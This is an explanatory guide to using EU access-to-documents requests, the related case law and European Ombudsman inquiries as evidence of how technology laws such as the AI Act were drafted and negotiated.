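# Access-to-documents requests as evidence about how technology regulation is made

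## What is an access-to-documents request?

An access-to-documents request is a written application to a European Union institution for records it holds. The right to make one comes from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Regulation 1049/2001 sets the procedure. Journalists, companies, campaigners, lawyers and academics all make these requests. Researchers who study technology regulation can use them to find out how a rule got its wording.

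The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the makers and users of AI systems according to the risk those systems pose. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to treat every system on a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, as high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the final law, a system on that list is exempt from most of the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The official texts show that the Council and the Parliament each included an earlier form of this exemption in their negotiating positions, but not which government pressed for it first or whether a company had already suggested it. The written comments that governments submitted during the Council's negotiation could identify the government. A company's position paper could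 help show whether the company played a part, provided the file also shows which official received it and when.

### How an EU law is made, and which records each stage produces

The Commission drafts the proposal. Its officials consult the public, meet companies and campaigners, and write an impact assessment that compares the options. This stage produces consultation responses, meeting minutes, correspondence and internal drafts. The proposal then goes to the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, and to the European Parliament. In the Council, a working party of national officials negotiates the member states' joint position article by article. The government holding the rotating presidency circulates compromise texts, and the other governments send back comments. Many of these papers are marked LIMITE, which restricts their distribution to the public. In Parliament,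 a committee prepares the position, and Parliament publishes the amendments that members table under their own names. Negotiators from all three institutions then settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Their working record is the four-column document, a table of the three institutions' texts and the draft compromise. Parliament and Council vote on the result, and it appears in the EU's Official Journal.

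Much of the detail comes after the main law is adopted. The Commission adopts delegated and implementing acts, which are secondary rules made under powers that the main law gives it. It also asks private standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which are technical standards that firms can follow to show compliance. These steps leave drafts and correspondence too.

Two other technology laws, both from 2022, went through the same stages. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal content, and the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The Digital Markets Act bans the most powerful platforms, which the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", from certain practices that shut out competitors.

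### Who may ask, and for what

The right belongs to any EU citizen, anyone who lives in a member state, and any company or association with its registered office in one. Institutions can choose to accept applications from others, and many do, according to the guide for applicants by the European Ombudsman (2025), the official who investigates complaints about EU bodies. The institution may ask for a postal address, partly to check who is entitled to apply. Applicants can write in any official EU language, by email or through a web form, and need not give reasons. Electronic copies through the register and paper copies of fewer than 20 pages are free.

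The Regulation binds the Parliament, the Council and the Commission directly, and EU agencies through their own founding laws. The Court of Justice and the European Central Bank follow separate rules. The Regulation does not cover national ministries, even when they hold papers about an EU law. A researcher who wants those papers sends a freedom of information (FOI) request, which is the equivalent request to a national, regional or local authority under that country's law.

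The definition of a document is wide. Article 3, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2000)30*, defines it as "any content whatever its medium" on a matter within the institution's responsibilities. This includes work emails, and database content if the database's ordinary users can extract it with the software they already have. In the Ombudsman's view, it also includes text messages about work. The Regulation covers documents that an institution has received as well as those its staff wrote, so researchers studying lobbying can request a company's letter once the Commission holds it. The company cannot veto its release. Officials consult the company if they are unsure whether a confidentiality ground applies, and then decide for themselves, though the company can go to court to try to stop them. A member state can ask an institution not to disclose a document that the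 state supplied, but it too has to rely on one of the legal grounds for refusal.

An institution has no duty to create a document in order to answer a request. If its officials state that they do not hold the requested document, the courts presume this is true until the applicant produces evidence against it, for example that the procedure in question normally generates such a document. The Commission also takes the position that the Regulation covers only documents registered in its official filing system.

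Applicants must describe the documents they want precisely enough for officials to find them, which is difficult when the public registers are incomplete. They usually get round this by first asking for a list of the documents on a subject and then choosing from it. For the AI Act clause, a request for "member states' written comments on Article 6" between two dates would be workable. A request for everything on the AI Act would start a negotiation over its size, which the Regulation calls looking for a "fair solution". If the two sides can't agree, EU case-law allows the institution to refuse a request that would impose a disproportionate amount of work.

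### From the first reply to the General Court

The time limit runs from the day the institution registers the request, which may be later than the day the applicant sent it. Officials then have 15 working days to release the documents or give written reasons for refusing. In exceptional cases, such as a very long document, they may take another 15 if they tell the applicant beforehand and explain why. The law sets no penalty for missing the limit, as the European Parliament noted in *Public access to documents* (2026).

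An applicant who is refused all or part of a request has 15 working days to make a confirmatory application, which is an appeal to the same institution. An applicant can also appeal if the institution misses its deadline to reply. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026), the department that holds the documents answers first requests, and a unit of the Commission's Secretariat-General handles appeals. The review is therefore independent of that department, but not of the Commission. The appeal has the same time limit as the first request, 15 working days with a possible extension of 15 more, so the whole procedure should take at most twelve weeks.

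A request can go unanswered for more than a year. In the case behind the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, a man asked the Commission in January 2024 for a copy of a message from the French president to the Commission's president about the EU-Mercosur trade talks. He heard nothing, and appealed in May 2025. Commission representatives argued that by waiting 15 months he had left his request "dormant". The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected the argument in June 2026, reasoning that the right to appeal against silence exists to protect applicants and does not free the institution from its duty to reply.

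If the appeal, called a confirmatory application, fails or the institution does not answer it in time, the applicant can complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. An applicant who skips the confirmatory application can do neither.

A complaint to the Ombudsman is free, needs no lawyer and can be made up to two years later. Her staff can inspect the withheld documents, question officials and propose a compromise. If she finds maladministration, meaning that the institution acted improperly, she can recommend disclosure but cannot order it. In the Mercosur case, her recommendation obliged the Commission only to send a detailed opinion within three months.

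A court case needs a lawyer, and the applicant must file within two months. The losing side normally pays the other's costs. The judges can also read the documents and annul the refusal, and their judgment binds the institution. An annulment does not itself release the documents, because the institution must then decide again in line with the judgment and may find a different ground for refusing. Of the General Court rulings in 2025 that the Commission reported, two annulled the Commission's decision, three annulled it in part and two dismissed the challenge. The General Court of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026) describes a November 2026 ruling in a case brought by a citizens' committee that campaigns against caged farming. The committee won its main complaint, that the Commission had failed in its duty to set a new timetable for its promised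 measures, but the judges let stand the Commission's refusal to open the file.

Applicants have to choose early between complaining to the Ombudsman and going to court. The Ombudsman may not investigate facts that are or have been before a court, and a complaint to her does not suspend the two-month deadline for bringing a case. Complaining is free, but by the time the complaint is closed, the applicant will usually have missed the deadline to seek a binding court ruling.

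### The grounds for refusal

Article 4 of the Regulation lists the exceptions, the legal grounds for withholding a document. They differ mainly in how much the public interest in disclosure counts against them.

An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence and military matters, international relations, or the financial, monetary or economic policy of the EU or a member state, however much the public would gain from release. The courts give officials wide latitude in judging the harm. Article 4 lists privacy in the same paragraph as these exceptions, but EU data protection law lets an institution disclose a name if the applicant shows a specific need for it in the public interest and the person's own legitimate interests do not outweigh that need. The Ombudsman's guide acknowledges that this can make unredacted copies very difficult to obtain. A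 researcher may receive an email that shows the company and the date but has both correspondents' names blacked out.

An overriding public interest can require disclosure even when a document falls under the exceptions protecting commercial interests, including intellectual property; court proceedings and legal advice; or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. The applicant should argue that such an interest exists, and it normally has to be more specific than a general appeal to openness. The guide gives the example of a clinical study report that would let people check whether an approved medicine is safe. A private interest, such as wanting the documents for one's own lawsuit, does not count.

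Under the exception for decisions, an institution must withhold a document while a decision is pending if its release would "seriously undermine" the institution's decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. The word "seriously" appears in no other exception. Once the institution has decided, the exception covers only opinions for internal use in its deliberations and preliminary consultations, and no longer protects statistics and other factual background. The AI Act became law in 2024, so an applicant who was refused under this exception during the negotiations can ask again now that it covers less.

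The exception for pending decisions is in tension with recital 6 of the same law. The recital, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Public access to European Parliament, Council and Commission documents*, calls for wider access when the institutions act as legislators, "while at the same time preserving the effectiveness" of their decision-making. Most disputes over legislative files depend on how that sentence is interpreted, and EU judges have tended to favour openness.

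To use any exception, officials must explain how disclosure would cause harm that is reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical. They must release the parts of a document that no exception covers. An exception lasts only as long as the content justifies it, up to a maximum of 30 years, which can be extended for privacy, commercial interests and classified papers. However, applicants can no longer assume that they will get a document-by-document answer. For some classes of document, such as state aid files, the courts accept a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an institution refuse the whole class without examining each item. The applicant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that an investigation has ended. Commercial information more than five years old is not presumed to be sensitive, though a company's trade secrets can stay protected for much longer.

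These rules have stood since 2001. The Commission proposed amendments in 2008 and 2011, and withdrew both in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A year later Anjinho told a Council working party that the law dated from "a world of paper files and physical archives", according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudswoman calls for overhaul of outdated public access to documents law* (2026). Press organisations make a narrower demand in the letter in PEN International's *European Union* (2026), asking the Commission to revoke the internal rules on access it adopted in December 2024.

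### The American and British laws

The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone, of any nationality, request records from federal executive agencies. It does not cover Congress, so a researcher can ask the Department of Commerce for its emails about AI policy but has no such right to a congressional committee's drafts. The EU Regulation does cover legislators. American agencies have 20 working days to respond. A requester who loses the internal appeal can sue in a federal court, where the judge reviews the refusal afresh and can order the agency to release the records, which the General Court cannot do.

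The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers ministries, local councils and both Houses of Parliament, which also have 20 working days to reply. It gives a right to information, while the EU law gives a right to documents. After an internal review, the requester can complain for free to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator whose decisions bind public bodies unless a tribunal overturns them. The free complaint in the EU leads to a recommendation instead of a binding decision.

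### Four ways records reach the public

Some records are available without a request. Article 12 of the Regulation requires the institutions to make legislative documents directly accessible, subject to the exceptions, and the three lawmaking institutions run a joint website, the EU Law Tracker, that lists the available papers for each proposal. The documents published this way are usually formal texts such as proposals, amendments and adopted positions. Officials' messages to one another and the material they receive from companies mostly become public through requests, and then only to the extent that the request covers them and the exceptions allow.

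Lawsuits can also bring out records, either by forcing an institution to reconsider a refusal to release them or, when the dispute is about something else, by putting internal papers into the court file. The second happens above all in the United States, where each side can compel the other to produce evidence before trial. EU courts give outsiders less access, and there is a general presumption against releasing the parties' written arguments while a case is pending.

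A leak bypasses access-to-documents law. Somebody with access to a document passes it on without permission, often unredacted and while the negotiation is still running. The institution does not have to confirm that the text is genuine, and under EU case-law the leak does not oblige it to release the document officially. It can therefore lawfully refuse a researcher's request for a four-column document that the researcher already has.

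## What have the EU courts ruled on access to lawmaking files?

Between 2008 and 2026, EU judges worked out, one kind of document at a time, how the exception for pending decisions fits with the call for wider access in recital 6 of the Regulation. The cases concerned subjects such as asylum, policing and pesticides, and none was about the AI Act. But the rulings apply to every EU law, so they determine which AI Act documents a researcher has a right to see. Parties can appeal the General Court's rulings to the Court of Justice on points of law.

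### Legal advice and the names of governments

In October 2002 Maurizio Turco, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Council for the papers on the agenda of a ministers' meeting. One was an opinion by the Council's lawyers on a draft directive about the reception of asylum seekers. The Council refused to release it, saying that it relied on such advice to make sure its laws were compatible with the treaties, and that publishing the advice could cast doubt on the legality of the laws it went on to adopt. It added that openness in general could not be an overriding public interest, because that argument would apply to every legal opinion it held. The court now called the General Court agreed with the Council.

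Turco and the Swedish government appealed, and in July 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. The European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *The Court authorises, in principle, access to legal advice* (2008), sets out three steps. The Council must first check that the document contains legal advice, whatever its title. It must then ask whether releasing the relevant parts would harm its interest in receiving frank and complete advice. Finally, it must consider whether a public interest outweighs that harm. The judges accepted that openness in lawmaking can be such an interest. They rejected the argument about legal doubt, reasoning that open debate about a law's legality gives citizens more confidence in that law.

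The Council must therefore, in principle, disclose its lawyers' opinions on draft laws. It can still refuse if an opinion is particularly sensitive or deals with questions that go well beyond the draft law, but it must give detailed reasons. These opinions can show researchers whether the Council's lawyers doubted a compromise that ministers went on to accept. The Council continued to withhold some of them. Kyriazis, who teaches EU law in Thessaloniki, analyses two later challenges, brought in 2021 by the environmental law group ClientEarth and the legal scholar Päivi Leino-Sandberg. The General Court annulled those refusals too.

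The next dispute was about whether the Council could withhold the names of governments that proposed amendments. In December 2008 Access Info Europe, a transparency group based in Madrid, asked for a Council note listing amendments proposed by national delegations in a working party. The draft law was a revision of the access Regulation itself. The Council released the text of the amendments but removed the names of the four governments behind them, saying that delegations would lose room for manoeuvre if the public knew who had proposed what. The campaign group Statewatch had already put the complete note online on the day officials wrote it.

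The General Court annulled the Council's refusal in 2011, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2013) dismissed the Council's appeal. The Czech Republic and Spain had argued that people could debate the proposals without knowing who had made them. The judges answered that the Regulation gives access to the whole content of a document, including who wrote it, unless disclosure creates a genuine risk of harm. They also upheld the General Court's reasoning, including its point that democratic legitimacy requires those who propose legislation to answer for it publicly.

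This ruling matters more than any other for the exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act, because a list of anonymous comments could not show which government asked for the exemption first. However, an applicant can't use the access Regulation to recover a name that officials never wrote down. By July 2009 the working party's reports on that Regulation referred to "a certain number of delegations" instead of naming them. The Council of the EU's *Evaluation of the impact of the Court ruling in case C-280/11 P* (2016) records that, after the Council lost its appeal, Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, considered three options for naming governments in papers on pending laws.

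### Trilogue tables and impact assessments

Emilio De Capitani, a former secretary of the Parliament's civil liberties committee, brought three of the cases that followed. In April 2015 he asked the Parliament for the four-column documents from all ongoing trilogues. The Parliament replied that there were too many, so he narrowed his request to laws on justice, home affairs and data protection. The Parliament then found seven tables and released five in full. In the other two, which concerned a new law for the EU police agency Europol, it blanked out the fourth column. That column contained the information the public lacked, which was the provisional compromise in one table and the Council presidency's first reactions to the Parliament's amendments in the other.

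According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2018), the Parliament argued that police cooperation was a sensitive subject. It said publication during the talks would expose its negotiators to pressure from national authorities and interest groups, and would make the Council presidency more guarded with the negotiators. It also relied on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", arguing that an unfinished text would mislead readers about the institutions' positions.

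The Council and the Commission joined the case on the Parliament's side and asked for a general presumption of confidentiality for the fourth column for as long as a trilogue lasts, which was more than the Parliament had claimed in its refusal. The judges rejected this request. EU courts had accepted such presumptions only for clearly defined files in administrative or court proceedings, such as merger reviews, and never for lawmaking. The Parliament itself had told the court that 70 to 80 per cent of EU laws were adopted after a trilogue, and that the two legislators mostly approved the agreed text without substantial changes. The judges concluded that the tables were part of the legislative process and annulled the Parliament's refusal.

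Martines (2018), in *Transparency of Legislative Procedures and Access to Acts of Trilogues*, notes that this was the General Court's first ruling on trilogue documents. The ruling requires the institutions to examine each request case by case, as Access Info pointed out, but does not oblige them to publish the tables on their own initiative. A researcher who obtains the successive versions of a table can see at which meeting a phrase entered the compromise. The fourth column often doesn't show who suggested the phrase, so it has to be read alongside the governments' comments and the negotiators' correspondence.

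In September 2018 the Court of Justice dealt with an earlier stage, the Commission's preparation of a proposal. ClientEarth had asked for impact assessment papers on possible environmental laws, including a draft report and the opinion of the internal board that reviews the Commission's assessments. The Commission refused in 2014. The General Court upheld the refusal, ruling that the Commission could presume, without examining each paper, that releasing impact assessment documents would seriously undermine its work on a policy proposal, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *European Court of Justice rules on access to documents*. On appeal the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal, according to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's entry on the case, *CJEU Case C-57/16 P / Judgment*.

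Draft impact assessments can show which options officials considered and which they preferred before the politicians decided. ClientEarth says the released papers showed that the Commission had favoured a binding directive before it settled for guidance documents. This is the winning party's account, but it illustrates what the final published texts can leave out. ClientEarth has since challenged the Commission's 2024 access rules in the General Court, arguing that they conflict with the 2018 judgment.

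### Governments' comments in Council working parties

The Council's secretariat compiles written comments from a working party's members into working papers coded "WK". In 2021 the Council refused to give De Capitani WK papers on an amendment to the EU directive on company accounts. The papers included governments' comments on the text and proposed changes to it. The General Court annulled the refusal in January 2023, finding that release would not seriously undermine the legislative process, according to JURIST's *European General Court rules EU Council documents must be publicly accessible* (2023).

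Council lawyers have often described working-party discussions as technical exchanges that commit no government. The General Court rejected that argument in its 2023 judgment, which it relied on again in October 2025. Delegates speak on a mandate from their governments, and the Council is acting as a lawmaker when they do. Whether a paper is "technical", early or informal therefore does not decide whether the exception covers it.

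In both cases, De Capitani argued that the Lisbon Treaty, which requires the Council to meet in public when it debates and votes on draft laws, had made the exception for pending decisions obsolete for legislative documents. The judges rejected this argument, holding that the treaty provision on public meetings does not govern access to documents. The institutions can still withhold a legislative document in a duly justified case.

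The 2025 case arose from the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum. De Capitani had asked the Council for two compilations of governments' comments, one on a draft regulation on asylum and migration management and the other on a new version of Eurodac, the EU database of biometric data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants. The Council refused, arguing that the negotiations were sensitive, that the comments were preliminary, and that publication would reveal the governments' trade-offs and so weaken the Council in its talks with the Parliament. Belgium, Finland and Sweden supported De Capitani, and France supported the Council. The court annulled the refusal, and its judgment contains the fullest recent explanation of what the institutions must show to justify a refusal.

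### The test for refusing access to a pending file

An institution that relies on the exception for pending decisions must explain how releasing the requested document would specifically and actually undermine its decision-making. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. The harm must also be serious, which the courts take to mean a substantial effect on the decision-making process. Judges review the refusal based on the reasons the institution stated in it and the situation on the day it was issued.

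In *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025), the EU General Court repeated that an institution refusing access to documents does not need evidence that disclosure risks harm, provided its refusal contains "tangible elements" from which a reader can infer the risk. El Harch's note on the case, *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, describes the standard as "evidence-based", which is somewhat stronger than the judgment's wording.

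The Council failed even this milder requirement. The judges agreed with Finland that the Council's reasons would apply equally to any working-party paper that compiled governments' positions on a sensitive law. After ordering the Council to produce the two papers and reading them, the judges concluded that it could have described their contents and the state of each negotiation without revealing any government's position.

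France gave the court more concrete reasons. It said that the Eurodac paper contained security information about the limitations of the existing database, and that actors hostile to the EU could use the comments to disrupt the negotiations. The court disregarded these points because the Council had not included them in its refusal. If it had, the refusal might have stood. Likewise, an institution withholding a paper on AI legislation has a much better case if it can describe a specific danger in that paper, such as details of how a security test works, than if it only calls the negotiations delicate.

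### The argument for room to think

Most of these refusals rest on a claim about how people negotiate, which the Council set out at length in the Access Info case. It argued that officials in a working party often try out ideas before their government has settled on a position, and that they need a "negotiating space" in which to change their minds. If the public could see who had said what, the Council said, delegates would wait for formal instructions before speaking, governments would find it harder to abandon their first demands, and agreement would come more slowly. In the 2025 case it added that a government might criticise a text in a working party and then have to defend it after taking over the rotating presidency.

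The judges did not deny that negotiators need some room, but held that governments can still compromise after disclosing their opening positions, because the public is well able to understand that those positions may change. Governments already accept that the views they state in a working party may evolve. The EU treaties also oblige them to cooperate sincerely with one another, and the judges saw no sign that disclosure would stop them from doing so. Outside pressure can justify secrecy only if the institution establishes that the pressure is real and shows that it would probably have a substantial effect on the decision.

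This answer settles who has to justify secrecy, but not whether delegates become more guarded when they expect their words to be published. The court files contain little evidence on that, and the most useful comes from the Statewatch leak of 2008. The Council claimed that the leak had slowed the revision of the access Regulation, but the General Court found that the new treaty, the European elections and the change of Commission could account for the delay. The Council also blamed the leak when governments' names disappeared from the working party's reports. The Court replied that Access Info's lawsuit could explain this too. Whether the leak or the lawsuit was the cause, officials seem to have reacted to exposure by writing less down. That gives some support to the Council's claim that openness changes behaviour, although the Council never showed that it harmed the negotiation.

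### Committee votes and papers linked to a lawsuit

After a law is adopted, the Commission often has to submit its implementing acts to a committee of national officials, a procedure known as comitology. Some implementing acts under the AI Act go through such a committee, so a March 2026 judgment about pesticides is relevant to how the details of AI regulation are decided.

In December 2020 ClientEarth asked the Commission for documents showing governments' positions and votes on two pesticide ingredients, cypermethrin and mancozeb. The Commission identified 103 documents. At first it withheld 87 entirely, released five in part and said the rest were already public. It later released some more material, and justified withholding the remainder by citing committee confidentiality rules, the trust between governments and the Commission, and pressure from stakeholders with conflicting interests.

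*Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2026) rejects all three reasons. A committee's rules of procedure cannot protect documents beyond what the Regulation allows. The Commission had described the damage to trust in terms that applied to committees in general, and had not linked the pressure it complained of to the release of these papers. ClientEarth also argued that votes on decisions the Commission had already taken could not be internal opinions, because a vote is a government's final position. The judges disagreed and held that the exception can cover votes, but found that the Commission had again failed to justify using it.

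The Court of Justice ruled in February 2026 that governments' votes on administrative EU acts are not covered by a general presumption of confidentiality. Van Vooren and Sturla (2026) report the ruling from the winning side in *EU Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality for Member State Votes*, because Van Vooren and his law firm, Covington & Burling, brought the case.

The judges upheld the Commission's refusal to release four of the papers, which contained comments from Italy, Ireland, Portugal and Germany on mancozeb. Two manufacturers were challenging the EU's ban on that substance in court when the Commission refused, so the exception for court proceedings applied. Release would have given the manufacturers insight into the other side's views on the points in dispute, while they had no duty to reveal their own. ClientEarth argued that health and the environment created an overriding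 public interest, but the judges found this argument too general. Although the manufacturers' case had ended in 2023, three years before this judgment, the court assessed the refusal as of 2021.

If a company sues over an implementing act under the AI Act, EU institutions may refuse a researcher's request for papers closely connected with the lawsuit while it is running, including papers that officials wrote long before anyone sued. The researcher can ask again when the lawsuit ends.

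The judgment partly annuls one decision because the Commission's reasons were too general, and it leaves the Commission free to give better reasons next time. That is narrower than the account in ClientEarth (2026), which presented the ruling as a finding that the lack of transparency around pesticide authorisations is unlawful. No appeal appears to have followed this judgment or the one of October 2025.

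### Harmonised standards

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A firm that follows a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The standards bodies hold the copyright and usually sell the texts, so a citizen may have to pay to find out what compliance involves.

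Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this arrangement by asking the Commission for harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused to release them, to protect the standards body's commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The news service Agence Europe reported that the Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 5 March 2024. The judges reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because legislation gives them legal effects, so the public interest in reading the law outweighed the commercial interest in selling the text.

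The same reasoning should apply to an AI standard once the Commission has published a reference to it, since the AI Act gives such standards a similar legal effect. Researchers could then compare the standard with the Act and see where it requires less or more than the legislators wrote. The ruling is much less useful for finding out how the standard was made. Private standards bodies hold the drafts, comments and votes, and the Regulation does not bind them. An applicant can request only the documents that the Commission holds. The argument from the 2024 judgment is also weaker for a draft, because nobody can yet rely on a draft to show compliance with the law.

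### What a win delivers, and when

The 2025 migration case shows how the court's timetable compares with the legislators'.

| Date | The request | The two draft laws |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2023 | De Capitani asks for 33 Council working papers | Under negotiation |
| 24 April 2023 | The Council has by now released 27 in full and three in part, and refuses three | |
| 14 May 2023 | He makes a confirmatory application for two of the refused papers | |
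| 14 July 2023 | The Council confirms its refusal, and he later sues | Talks with the Parliament are under way on Eurodac and just beginning on asylum management |
| 14 May 2024 | The case is pending | The Parliament and the Council adopt both laws |
| 11–12 September 2024 | The Council makes the two papers available to anyone who asks | |
| 30 April 2025 | The General Court holds a hearing | |
| 29 October 2025 | The General Court annuls the refusal | |

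De Capitani had argued that the papers would help people understand the Council's intentions on migration, a major issue in the 2024 European elections. He won long after the elections, when the laws were 17 months old and the papers had been available for more than a year. The judgment established that the Council should not have refused access on the grounds it gave in 2023, but it did not give him any additional documents.

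Other applicants waited even longer. Turco's case took almost six years from request to final judgment, and Access Info's took nearly five. ClientEarth's pesticide case took more than five, partly because the General Court paused it until an appeal in a similar dispute was decided. De Capitani's Europol case took just under three years. During that case, the Parliament put the disputed tables in its public register after somebody else asked for them in October 2016. The Council and the Commission then argued that De Capitani no longer had any reason to sue. The judges disagreed because the Parliament was likely to refuse similar requests for the same reasons, and because he had asked for documents on laws still being negotiated.

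Suing for access to files on a pending law therefore mostly helps later applicants, who can cite the judgment in a confirmatory application. How much it helps them depends on whether officials follow the judgment. De Capitani was dissatisfied with how the institutions applied his 2018 victory and decided to sue again, according to Agence Europe's *Mr De Capitani to bring new case on access to documents*. The Council's refusal of July 2023 came less than six months after the General Court had rejected very similar reasoning. El Harch concludes that the Council still works on an implicit presumption of confidentiality. Eccles and Brzeziński (2026), in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*, describe the pesticide ruling as the latest in a series of setbacks for the Commission.

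The Council's record is better than these defeats suggest. Within seven weeks it gave De Capitani full or partial access to 30 of the 33 papers he requested, while at least some of the laws concerned were still under negotiation. Belgium, although it was supporting De Capitani, told the court that the Council had also decided after 2020 to publish more kinds of legislative document from the outset. Court cases arise only from refusals, so they are weak evidence of how often officials release requested documents.

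De Capitani also asked the court to annul what he described as the Council's decision not to put the released papers in its public register. The judges declared this claim inadmissible. The Regulation says that institutions should make legislative documents directly accessible, but in the judges' view an individual's right of access does not include a right to have a document published. El Harch sees the same limit in the 2025 judgment on the Commission president's text messages, since judges can annul a refusal but cannot order an institution to change how it keeps or publishes its records. When De Capitani sued, the papers he had received were still missing from the register, so anyone else who wanted them had to request them from the Council.

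## What has the European Ombudsman found about secrecy in lawmaking?

In access cases, the General Court reviews refusals that requesters have challenged. The European Ombudsman can also ask why officials never wrote something down, or why they publish so little until somebody requests it, and she can open an inquiry without a complaint. Emily O'Reilly, who held the post from 2013 to 2025, opened two such inquiries into how the EU makes its laws. Her successor, Teresa Anjinho, has handled the more recent disputes over technology rules.

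### What an inquiry can reach

The Ombudsman's staff can read documents that an institution withholds from applicants. When European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry into AI standards in September 2025, she gave the Commission a month to produce six sets of records. They included the results of its internal reviews of the draft standards, and a list of the names and affiliations of the people on the committee writing them. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, also asked the Commission 13 questions. The campaign group that complained to her had already asked the Commission for the affiliations, and the Commission had replied that it did not hold them.

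By April 2026 the Commission had supplied files for inspection, including material from the standards bodies, which are not subject to the access Regulation. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records that Anjinho then asked for her staff to meet Commission officials. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

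If the Commission considers a document confidential, the Ombudsman can inspect it but cannot pass it to the complainant or anyone else without the Commission's agreement, and her office deletes its copy soon after the inquiry ends. The public gets her findings and whatever description of the documents she can publish. These are useful second-hand evidence for researchers because she has read the documents and has no stake in the policy, but outsiders cannot check her reading.

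If an institution rejects a recommendation, the Ombudsman's last resort is a special report to the European Parliament. The Parliament can debate the report and vote to support her, but neither of them can order the institution to comply.

### Trilogues and the Council's working parties

O'Reilly opened the first of her two inquiries, OI/8/2015, in May 2015. Her staff inspected the three institutions' trilogue files on two finished laws, and she invited the public to comment. In July 2016 she closed the inquiry with proposals and no finding of maladministration. She asked the institutions to publish trilogue dates, general agendas and each side's starting position while the talks were under way, and to name the people politically responsible for the talks. She said publication of the four-column documents could wait until the negotiations had ended.

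Two years later, the General Court's Europol judgment went further than O'Reilly on access to the four-column tables, but only for people who make a request, and she wanted the institutions to publish without one. Progress on that has been slow. The three institutions agreed in April 2016 to set up a joint database on the state of legislative files, but its public website, the EU Law Tracker, opened only in 2024. A researcher who wants a four-column table usually still has to ask for it.

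The second inquiry, OI/2/2017, dealt with the Council's more than 150 committees and working parties. After her staff inspected the Council's files on three laws, O'Reilly concluded that the Council did not systematically record governments' names. The Access Info judgment was no help where note-takers had left the names out. O'Reilly also found that the Council marked too many papers LIMITE. She was concerned that citizens cannot hold a government to account for a position they cannot discover, and that ministers can then "blame Brussels" for laws they helped to make.

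In February 2018, O'Reilly found maladministration on both points. She recommended that the Council systematically record which government takes which position, adopt public criteria for the LIMITE marking, and review the marking of each paper before the law is adopted. The Council did not reply within the three-month deadline. She sent a special report to the Parliament that May, and the Parliament endorsed it in January 2019.

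From 2020 the Council began to publish more papers without waiting for a request, including progress reports and its mandates for talks with the Parliament. But these measures left the Ombudsman's first recommendation, on recording who said what, largely unanswered. As a result, if a government's delegate raised the idea of the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption in a meeting but not in written comments, the record may show only that some delegations supported it.

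### Who the Commission hears before it proposes a law

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order online services to detect child sexual abuse material. It had met with Thorn, an American organisation that describes itself as non-governmental and develops and sells tools for finding such material. A journalist requested the records, and the Commission refused full access to four documents. The Ombudsman recommended wider disclosure so that the public could see how outside advice had informed the proposal and check that the Commission had acted independently.

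The Commission refused to follow the Ombudsman. It said there was no overriding public interest in disclosure because Thorn had only provided expertise and had not tried to influence the proposal, and that release would harm Thorn's commercial interests. In *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request*, she replied that the Commission itself had described the documents as covering "Thorn's views on legislation and regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Thorn offered only expertise. She added that much of the supposedly sensitive material was general, or Thorn had already published it. Since national authorities had already released the documents under their own FOI laws, she questioned how disclosure by the Commission could still do damage. She confirmed her finding of maladministration.

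The Ombudsman criticized the refusal to disclose documents, not the meetings. Officials drafting a law on detection have good reason to ask the makers of detection tools what the tools can do. But the inquiry established that Thorn stood to gain customers if the law required detection, and that the documents recorded its opinions on regulation as well as its technical knowledge. It did not establish that the Commission changed any provision because of what Thorn said.

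A later applicant, who asked for the Commission's exchanges with an organisation and with Europol about combating child sexual abuse online, had more success. The Commission identified 14 documents, released parts of 11 and withheld three, then did not answer the confirmatory application. Anjinho opened an inquiry in August 2025 (case 1958/2025/NH) and asked for a prompt reply. When none came in time, she asked to inspect the documents. The Commission eventually answered and granted wider access. She closed the case as settled in May 2026, almost ten months after the applicant had complained, and expressed regret at the Commission's delay (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents*, 2026).

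The Commission can also hear from fewer outsiders by skipping a public consultation. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings in Commission's drafting* reported that in November 2025 Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three proposals it considered urgent. One was Omnibus I, a package that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers. The Commission had not applied some of its own rules on consultation and impact assessment, and The Good Lobby's *Record high complaints to the European Ombudsman* reported that it had also failed to document adequately why. Without an open consultation, there are no published responses to compare with the final text, so researchers have only the records of whichever meetings officials chose to hold.

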